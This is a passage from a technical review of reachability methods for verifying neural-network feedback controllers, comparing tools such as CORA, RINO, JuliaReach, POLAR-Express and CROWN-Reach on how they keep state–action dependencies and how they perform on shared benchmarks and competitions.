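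The undecided problem was a double pendulum whose four variables all start in ranges 0.3 wide. As long as reduction keeps the starting symbols, their coefficients in the final set show which starting variable affects that set most. The algorithm halves that variable's range and tries again. It proved the specification after 19 such splits, which took 5.1 seconds in total.

Trapiello and colleagues also compared the splitting rule with an exhaustive search, using a small network that models a robot arm. For one safety limit, the rule needed eight splits. No sequence of six or fewer splits was enough, and only 18 of about 54,900 possible sequences of seven worked.

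There is less evidence for polynotopes, because the experiments tested them only on isolated networks with two inputs and two outputs, not in a feedback loop. For a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, the computation took 3.3 seconds, and the sets closely followed the curved shape of the true outputs.

### Exact graphs with binary unknowns

Error symbols are necessary because a line or a parabola cannot match the corner of a ReLU. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) removes the error by adding binary unknowns, which can select the linear piece that applies. The paper shows that such a hybrid zonotope can represent a ReLU network exactly and computes exact reachable sets for the feedback loop. A companion paper, *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang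 and Xu, 2025), uses constrained zonotopes, a simpler set type without binary unknowns, to compute exact and over-approximated sets for linear plants.

Exact methods take more computation as the network and the time horizon grow. The exact output set can have a separate convex piece for each on-off pattern of the neurons. Binary unknowns avoid listing these pieces, but a safety check still has to rule out every relevant combination of their values. If every neuron of the car-following controller could switch and needed one binary unknown per step, the description of the set after 50 steps would contain 5,000 binary unknowns.

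### CORA's polynomial zonotopes

CORA, the reachability tool that NNV uses for nonlinear plants, has its own method for neural controllers, presented in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022). The method describes each set with two kinds of unknowns. The dependent factors α can appear in several terms and can be raised to powers or multiplied together, much like the symbols of a polynotope. Each independent factor β appears in only one term, which is linear, and usually represents an error. All factors lie between −1 and 1.

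Like POLAR, CORA goes through the network layer by layer and encloses each activation function separately. It approximates the activation function of each neuron with a quadratic and adds the error as a new independent factor. The quadratic can come from a regression on ten sample points, a Taylor expansion or, for ReLU, a formula. On [−1, 1], the formula gives 0.25(z + 1)², the same polynomial as degree-2 POLAR, with the same error of ±0.125.

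In CORA, Kochdumper and colleagues join the network's output to the state by stacking the two descriptions, so that each factor of the state multiplies both its state term and its action term. A general product of the two sets would give each set its own factors. They emphasise that stacking preserves the dependencies between the sets. Their formula preserves them for the independent factors as well as the dependent ones, so old errors can also cancel.

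In the running example, the first step gives 0.5α₁ − 0.0625β₁ + 0.0625β₂, with radius 0.625. In the second step, the action contains −0.5 times this expression, including both β terms, so the radius falls to 0.39. The table compares the methods over five steps, assuming the zonotope methods never have to reduce their sets.

| Step | True radius | POLAR, degree 1 | Symbolic zonotopes | CORA, ReLU formula | Polynotopes, degree 2 |
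|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.17 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 1.93 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 3.31 | 0.24 | 0.095 | 0.056 |

The computed reachable sets shrink with every zonotope method and grow with POLAR, even though symbolic zonotopes use the same linear bounds on each neuron as degree-1 POLAR. This agrees with Kochdumper and colleagues' explanation that keeping the remainder in zonotope form prevents the rapid growth seen with Taylor models.

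CORA also has to limit the number of terms in its sets. Applying a quadratic function to h dependent terms can produce h(h + 3)/2 terms, so ten terms become 65 after one layer and 2,210 after two, before CORA merges identical terms. For deep networks, Kochdumper and colleagues recommend reducing the sets after each layer or using linear functions in some layers. Reduction moves small terms into new independent factors, so those parts of the action lose their link to the state.

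The dependent factors also connect each state to its starting state. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) proves this for plants without a neural controller. Inserting the factors of one starting state into the final polynomial zonotope gives a set that contains the state reached from there. In the paper's example, a nonlinear oscillator with two variables runs for one second, and the whole computed set is about 1.1 wide in both coordinates. Inserting the factors for the starting point (−0.9, 1.08), which are 0.5 and 0.4, reduces the set to a box of 0.10 by 0.54.

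The theorem guarantees that this smaller set is correct, but the set may still be large. If reduction has moved most of the set into independent factors, fixing the starting state barely narrows the result.

### RINO

*RINO*, by Goubault and Putot, uses affine forms, which are linear expressions in named unknowns and therefore equivalent to symbolic zonotopes. It treats the network as another nonlinear function in the plant's equation and propagates the same affine forms through both. Goubault and Putot say that correlations then propagate naturally through the components of the loop.

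The tool also bounds the derivatives of the closed-loop solution with respect to the starting state. It then uses the mean value theorem, as the Jacobian method does, to turn these into bounds on the state. For one step of the running example with the linear controller u = −0.5x, the derivative is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the contributions of the plant and controller also partly cancel in this method.

The smallest derivative gives an inner approximation, a set of values that the system is certain to reach. Comparing this set with the outer approximation shows how tight the outer one is without sampling. For Tora, RINO's outer interval for the first variable after five seconds is [0.022, 0.048], and the inner one is [0.029, 0.042]. The true range lies between them, so the outer interval is at most about twice as wide as the true one. For two of Tora's other variables, the inner approximation is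 empty, so this comparison can't be used to judge their outer intervals.

RINO needs differentiable activation functions, so it cannot analyse ReLU controllers. Goubault and Putot found that smaller time steps do not always improve its precision, because more steps mean more set approximations.

### JuliaReach's interface

JuliaReach propagates zonotopes through the network and Taylor models through the plant, using an existing analysis for each. Schilling and colleagues designed the conversion between zonotopes and Taylor models to lose as little information as possible. With n state variables and m actions, each control step works as follows.

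1. The tool has a Taylor model of the state. It turns the linear part of the polynomial into a zonotope and encloses the nonlinear terms and the remainder in a box. The sum of the two is a structured zonotope.
2. It propagates this zonotope through the network and reduces the output to a structured zonotope with 2m generators, of which m form a box.
3. It converts the output into a Taylor model of the actions. The m general generators become linear terms, and the box becomes the remainder. This conversion is exact.
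4. It joins the new model of the actions to the original model of the state, and computes the plant's motion.

The fourth step is the main improvement over a plain chain of tools. The plant analysis continues with the state's own Taylor model, which keeps all the relations among state variables in that model, including nonlinear ones. The rough conversion in the first step therefore affects only the network's input. The linear terms in the third step also preserve some of the relations among the actions, so the effects of two opposing thrusters can still cancel.

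The relation between state and action is lost because the polynomial for the actions has m variables of its own, each ranging over [−1, 1], and shares none with the state's model. In the running example, the state is s₁ and the reduced network output is −0.5y ± 0.25, where y is a new variable. The next state is s₁ − 0.5y ± 0.25, with radius 1.75. A decoupled analysis with the same lines around the neurons gives the same result, while symbolic zonotopes give a radius of 0.75.

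The network analysis already contains the missing information. A zonotope method propagates the generators of the state one by one, so it could record which part of the output came from which generator. The tool could then express that part in the state's variables. This would make the interface less general, whereas Schilling and colleagues wanted to treat both analyses as nearly black boxes.

JuliaReach can still prove difficult properties, sometimes by splitting the starting set. On a unicycle problem, the computed set slightly missed the goal in one coordinate until Schilling and colleagues split the starting set into 24 pieces. Trapiello and colleagues used symbolic zonotopes to verify the same starting set and goal without splitting. This fits the explanation that losing the link between state and action matters, but it is weak evidence because they analysed an Euler approximation.

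### Which tools keep the relation

Researchers classify these tools in contradictory ways. Wang and colleagues put JuliaReach, CORA and RINO among the methods that compute only ranges, and class only POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 as functional. Jafarpour and colleagues list JuliaReach as a functional method. Schilling and colleagues write that JuliaReach preserves most dependencies between control cycles, but Trapiello and colleagues object that it breaks the relation between the network's input and output. The CORA paper, which Schilling co-authored, lists lost dependencies as a weakness of JuliaReach.

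Part of the disagreement is about what "functional" means. Wang and colleagues call a method functional only if it describes the current state as a function of the starting state. Jafarpour and colleagues call a method functional if it composes approximate functions of the plant and the controller. Reach-LP meets the second definition but not the first, because it discards the starting state after every step.

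The algorithms settle most of the rest. The table shows what each one preserves as long as it does not reduce its sets.

| Method | State and action within a step | Current and starting state | Old errors shared by state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | Linear | None | Yes, through the newly stored set |
| POLAR | Polynomial | Polynomial | No |
| Symbolic zonotopes | Linear | Linear | Yes |
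| CORA | Polynomial | Polynomial | Yes, in linear terms |
| RINO | Linear | Linear | Yes |
| JuliaReach | None | Only through the plant's own motion | No |

Trapiello and colleagues are right about the link between state and action in JuliaReach, the link that matters most here. The claim by Schilling and colleagues holds for the relations inside the state's Taylor model, but the plant analysis cannot use these relations to match each action to its state. JuliaReach therefore belongs with the decoupled methods in how it treats the controller, although it handles the plant much more carefully than a chain that passes boxes.

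Wang and colleagues' classification of CORA does not fit CORA's published algorithm. They argue that polynomial zonotopes do not use the variables of the function that maps starting states to later ones. But when the starting set is a box, the dependent factors are the starting coordinates rescaled to [−1, 1], and by the 2019 theorem they remain valid for later states. The theorem does not cover neural controllers, but the network step keeps the same factors and uses them to link state and action.

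RINO is a similar case. Wang and colleagues describe its sets as intervals and interval Taylor series, but Goubault and Putot, who developed it, use affine forms with shared unknowns for both the network and the plant. These forms capture only linear relations, so RINO can lose more precision than POLAR on strongly nonlinear dynamics, but it does not reduce the controller's output to a range.

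## Tool comparisons on common benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran seven tools on the same problems, partly to test whether an analysis needs to track dependencies between states when the controller is a neural network. The tools that relate each action to its state solved most of the problems, while the simplest decoupled chains solved almost none. It is less certain how much of this gap comes from that relation, because the tools also differ in many other ways.

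### Seven tools and 29 problems

The main results table has 29 rows, each pairing a plant with a controller. Benchmarks 1 to 6 are small plants with two to four state variables. Each has four controllers with different activation functions, which makes 24 rows. The other five rows cover Mountain Car, car following, spacecraft docking, the orientation of a rotating body and a quadrotor. The controllers have 2 to 12 inputs and 32 to 300 hidden neurons.

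In most problems, the tool has to prove that every run reaches a target region within a given number of control steps. The verdict is "yes" if the tool proved the property, "no" if it disproved it, "unknown" if its sets were too large for it to do either, and "did not finish" if it crashed or ran out of memory.

Wang and colleagues tuned each tool for each problem, aiming for computed sets of similar size, and then compared the running times. If a tool could not solve a problem, they reported its result with the best settings they could find. All tools ran on a six-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

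One of the seven entries is a baseline that Wang and colleagues assembled themselves. It bounds the controller's output range with the network verifier α,β-CROWN and passes this range to Flow*.

| Tool | What the plant analysis receives | Rows decided | Decided among the 16 rows open to all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | Polynomial in the starting state | 29 of 29 | 16 |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotope sharing unknowns with the state | 25 of 28 | 13 |
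| Verisig 2.0 | Polynomial in the state's variables | 13 of 17 | 12 |
| RINO | Linear form sharing unknowns with the state | 12 of 17 | 12 |
| JuliaReach | Linear form with separate unknowns | 18 of 28 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | Range | 2 of 29 | 2 |
| NNV | Star set converted for CORA | 0 of 29 | 0 |

A row counts as decided if the verdict is "yes" or "no". Verisig 2.0 and RINO cannot analyse ReLU controllers, and CORA and JuliaReach have no result for Mountain Car, so the last column leaves out those rows.

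JuliaReach comes close to RINO and Verisig 2.0 even though it breaks the link between state and action. Its more careful treatment of the plant evidently makes up for part of the loss. Eight of its ten undecided rows belong to Benchmarks 2 and 5, so its total depends heavily on those two plants.

### An easy problem and a hard one

Benchmark 1 is the two-variable plant on which interval bounds failed in the ReachNN experiments. Its starting set is 0.1 wide in both variables, and every run must reach the target box [0, 0.2] × [0.05, 0.3] in 35 control steps. The table shows results for a sigmoid controller with two layers of 20 neurons, next to those for the 12-variable quadrotor, which requires 50 steps.

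| Tool | Benchmark 1, sigmoid controller | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express, 12 threads | Proved in 0.9 s | Proved in 529 s |
| RINO | Proved in 1.0 s | Crashed (division by zero) |
| CORA | Proved in 6.7 s | Failed after 20 steps, 2,297 s |
| JuliaReach | Proved in 16.9 s | Sets exploded after 25 steps, 61 s |
| Verisig 2.0 | Proved in 26.6 s | Failed in the first step, 17,940 s |
| NNV | Unknown after 14 s | Failed after 1 step, 326 s |
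| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | Unknown after 507 s | Failed after 3 steps, 370 s |

On Benchmark 1, every tool that keeps the link between state and action succeeded, and so did JuliaReach. On the quadrotor, keeping the link was not enough. Verisig 2.0 passes polynomials from the controller to the plant but did not complete a single step, while JuliaReach got further than CORA. With 12 state variables, the size of the polynomials and the errors inside the network can stop an analysis before the link makes a difference.

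### A strong verifier that passes on only a range

α,β-CROWN is among the best verifiers for isolated networks. It adds branch and bound to α-CROWN: if the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, for example into one case where a neuron is on and another where it is off, and bounds each case separately. Its ranges can be far tighter than those of interval arithmetic, so the baseline tests whether better ranges are enough to rescue a decoupled analysis.

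The baseline decided two of the 29 problems, both with the verdict "no", so it proved no properties. With a loose analysis, disproving a reach property can be easier than proving one, because the computed set only has to miss the target entirely. The result fits the running example, in which the decoupled sets grow by half at every step even with the exact output range.

The baseline was also slow, although α,β-CROWN itself is fast. Wang and colleagues explain that an oversized set slows every later control step. More neurons can switch over a larger set, so the verifier must check more cases. Flow* must also enclose the motion from more starting states at once, which requires larger remainders or shorter time steps.

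This is probably only part of the explanation. On Benchmark 4 with a sigmoid controller, the baseline's sets were tight enough to reach a verdict, and the problem has only ten control steps. The analysis still took 140 seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds for POLAR-Express. Much of that time may be fixed overhead from calling the verifier at every step.

The same family of verifiers does much better when it passes on more than a range of actions. Li and colleagues use it to bound the whole closed-loop map in discrete time. In continuous time, CROWN-Reach symbolically combines CROWN's linear bounds on the controller with Flow*'s Taylor models of the plant. Sasaki and colleagues report CROWN-Reach's results in the 2026 competition, which includes close counterparts of three of the problems above.

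| Problem | α,β-CROWN with Flow*, range only | CROWN-Reach, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tora, sigmoid controller | Unknown after 218 s | Proved in 7.1 s |
| Orientation of a rotating body | Unknown after 583 s | Proved in 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | Failed after 3 of 50 steps | Proved in 3,466 s, using 1,024 pieces |

The tools in both columns use a CROWN-type verifier for the network and Flow* for the plant, so this tool comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the link between state and action. It is still not a controlled experiment, because CROWN-Reach ran on a 64-core server with settings chosen by its developers and, on the quadrotor, also benefited from splitting the starting set.

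### What else differs between the tools

In the double-integrator experiment with Reach-LP, the decoupled and coupled versions used the same bounds on the network, so the 400-fold difference in error can be attributed to the decoupling. No two tools in the comparison by Wang and colleagues differ only in coupling. They differ in how they enclose the network, in the methods they use for the plant, and in their settings for step size, polynomial degree and number of terms.

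The results depend heavily on the tools' settings, and Wang and colleagues ran all the tools themselves, including their own. For example, CORA failed on the quadrotor after 20 steps in their test but succeeded in the 2026 competition, where CORA's developers chose the settings. A faster computer could not explain the change from failure to success.

NNV's score of zero is similarly misleading, because splitting the starting set can overcome the looseness of its bounds. In the test by Wang and colleagues, NNV returned "unknown" for all four controllers on Benchmark 6. That benchmark has the same starting set and target as one of the competition's Tora problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists two Tora controllers that NNV verified for this task, in 64 and 118 seconds. NNV had to split the starting set into 768 pieces for one and 384 for the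 other.

Reported running times for JuliaReach depend on which run is timed. JuliaReach normally reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up. Wang and colleagues timed the first run and got between 16 and 21 seconds on almost every small problem, even though the plants differed. They found that memory allocation took the largest share of the time. For the Tora task with a sigmoid controller, they measured 19.5 seconds, whereas the 2026 competition lists 0.15 seconds.

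On the quadrotor, CORA's computed sets did not contain all the simulated runs, so they were not valid enclosures. CORA's developers confirmed an internal bug, and Wang and colleagues fixed it and updated the results. A comparison based only on set size could have favored CORA because of this error, since a set that leaves out reachable states looks tight.

Sorting the tools by whether state and action share variables matches the results better than Wang and colleagues' division into "range" and "functional" methods, which puts NNV (score 0) and CORA (score 25) in the same class. Akinwande and colleagues also group CORA with POLAR, because both describe the network and the plant in the same format.

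### The competition in 2025 and 2026

In the competition, developers submit their own tools, which all run on the same server. This removes some of the problems above, but the developers still adjust the settings for each benchmark.

The benchmark set had seven problems in 2021, and Schilling and colleagues report that JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse all of them. They also compared it with Sherlock. On Tora, which has one action, Sherlock took 30 seconds, while JuliaReach had to split the starting set heavily and took 2,040 seconds. On a double pendulum with two actions and an airplane with six, both with slightly modified controllers, JuliaReach finished but Sherlock's sets diverged, because its method for preserving the link between state and action could not cope with several actions.

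The 2025 and 2026 competitions used the same 12 problems. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in both years, and their verdicts were essentially the same in 2026 as in 2025. NNV took part only in 2025. POLAR-Express, Verisig 2.0 and RINO took part in neither year, so these results cannot confirm POLAR-Express's perfect score.

The 12 problems contain 23 instances, but not all of them test the link between state and action. Eight come from VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose networks choose among nine instructions to the pilot. At each step, CROWN-Reach checks that only one instruction is possible over the current set. If so, a decoupled analysis loses nothing. In two others, the system violates its specification, which a single run can show. The remaining 13 instances need a proof with sets.

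| Tool | Representation | Decided, of 23 | Proved, of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds combined with Taylor models | 21 | 11 |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 20 | 10 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the plant | 15 | 9 |
| NNV (2025) | Star sets, with CORA for nonlinear plants | 15 | 6 |
| immrax | Linear bounds with intervals or polytopes | 6 | 4 |

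The figures are for 2026, except NNV's, and exclude a CORA proof that covers only part of the required starting set. immrax's results are not directly comparable because it assumes continuous feedback. For immrax on the rotating body, the results table marks the property as falsified, but the text describes it as verified. The count above follows the table.

CROWN-Reach and CORA completed the most proofs, and both relate the action to the state. CROWN-Reach uses linear relations and CORA uses polynomial ones, so a tool can do well overall without higher-degree relations. JuliaReach completed only one fewer proof than CORA, but it often had to split the starting set to do so.

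### How much computation a tighter relation saves

JuliaReach separates the action from the state, CROWN-Reach keeps a linear relation between them, and CORA keeps a polynomial one. The table compares their running times, in seconds, from the 2026 results. Where Sasaki and colleagues report a fixed division of the starting set, the number of pieces is in brackets.

| Problem | JuliaReach | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
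|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 0.49 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Tora, sigmoid controller | 0.15 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Tora, ReLU controller | 66 (240) | 2.9 (12) | 9.0 |
| Unicycle | 7.1 (21) | 11 | 8.0 |
| Double pendulum | 825 (72) | 67 (225) | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | Not proved | 135 (640) | 412 (recursive splitting) |
| Navigation, robust controller | 7.6 | 22 (25) | 2.3 |
| Quadrotor | Unknown | 3,466 (1,024) | 33 |

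Small differences in running time are weak evidence about the methods. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach became 2 to 3.5 times faster on several problems because its developers rewrote the Taylor model libraries, but its verdicts stayed the same.

JuliaReach was the fastest of the three tools on car following and on Tora with a sigmoid controller. Car following has a wide safety margin, and Tora starts from a set at most 0.03 wide in each coordinate and lasts only ten control steps. The error from losing the link between state and action has little time to grow, so preserving that link more tightly would not change whether the property is verified.

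Splitting the starting set can make a decoupled analysis practical when few variables are uncertain. In 2025, NNV used this approach to verify a pendulum with two state variables in 99 seconds, splitting the starting set into 1,400 pieces. CROWN-Reach took 0.6 seconds on the same problem without splitting.

The quadrotor has six uncertain variables, and JuliaReach could handle only starting ranges a hundred times narrower than required. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take a trillion (100^6) pieces. CROWN-Reach's linear relation reduced the number to 1,024, and CORA's polynomial relation cut the time by another factor of 100. A polynomial method helps most in cases like this, where several variables start in wide ranges and the plant is strongly nonlinear.

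Polynomial methods can also be fast on small plants. POLAR-Express solved most of the two-variable problems in the earlier comparison within a few seconds. Running time becomes a problem when there are many state variables. In the vehicle-platoon experiment, POLAR was far slower than the interval methods.

The double pendulum is an exception. CORA returned "unknown" with the most expressive representation, while the other two tools proved the property by splitting. Where to split may therefore matter as much as the polynomial degree. Akinwande and colleagues developed CLIPPER with this in mind. It puts the plant and the controller for all time steps into one computation graph, then chooses between splitting a neuron and refining the plant's enclosure. The method also preserves linear relations from one step to the next.

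The controller can affect running time more than the tool does. The two navigation controllers are the same size, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one.

No tool has fully solved the last two competition problems. In CartPole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof must cover 500 control steps and show that the cart's position and the pole's angle and rate of rotation stay within 0.001 of zero for the last two seconds. CORA proved this only for starting ranges 40 per cent as wide as required.

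The other is spacecraft docking, where the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear safety condition. However, CORA's computed sets grew out of control while the simulated runs appeared stable, and JuliaReach could prove the condition when the starting velocities covered half the required range. The plant is linear, so the growth probably starts with errors in enclosing a network of 512 tanh neurons over a large set of states. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all solved an easier version with a smaller network, exact starting velocities and starting positions that spanned 2 metres instead of 36.
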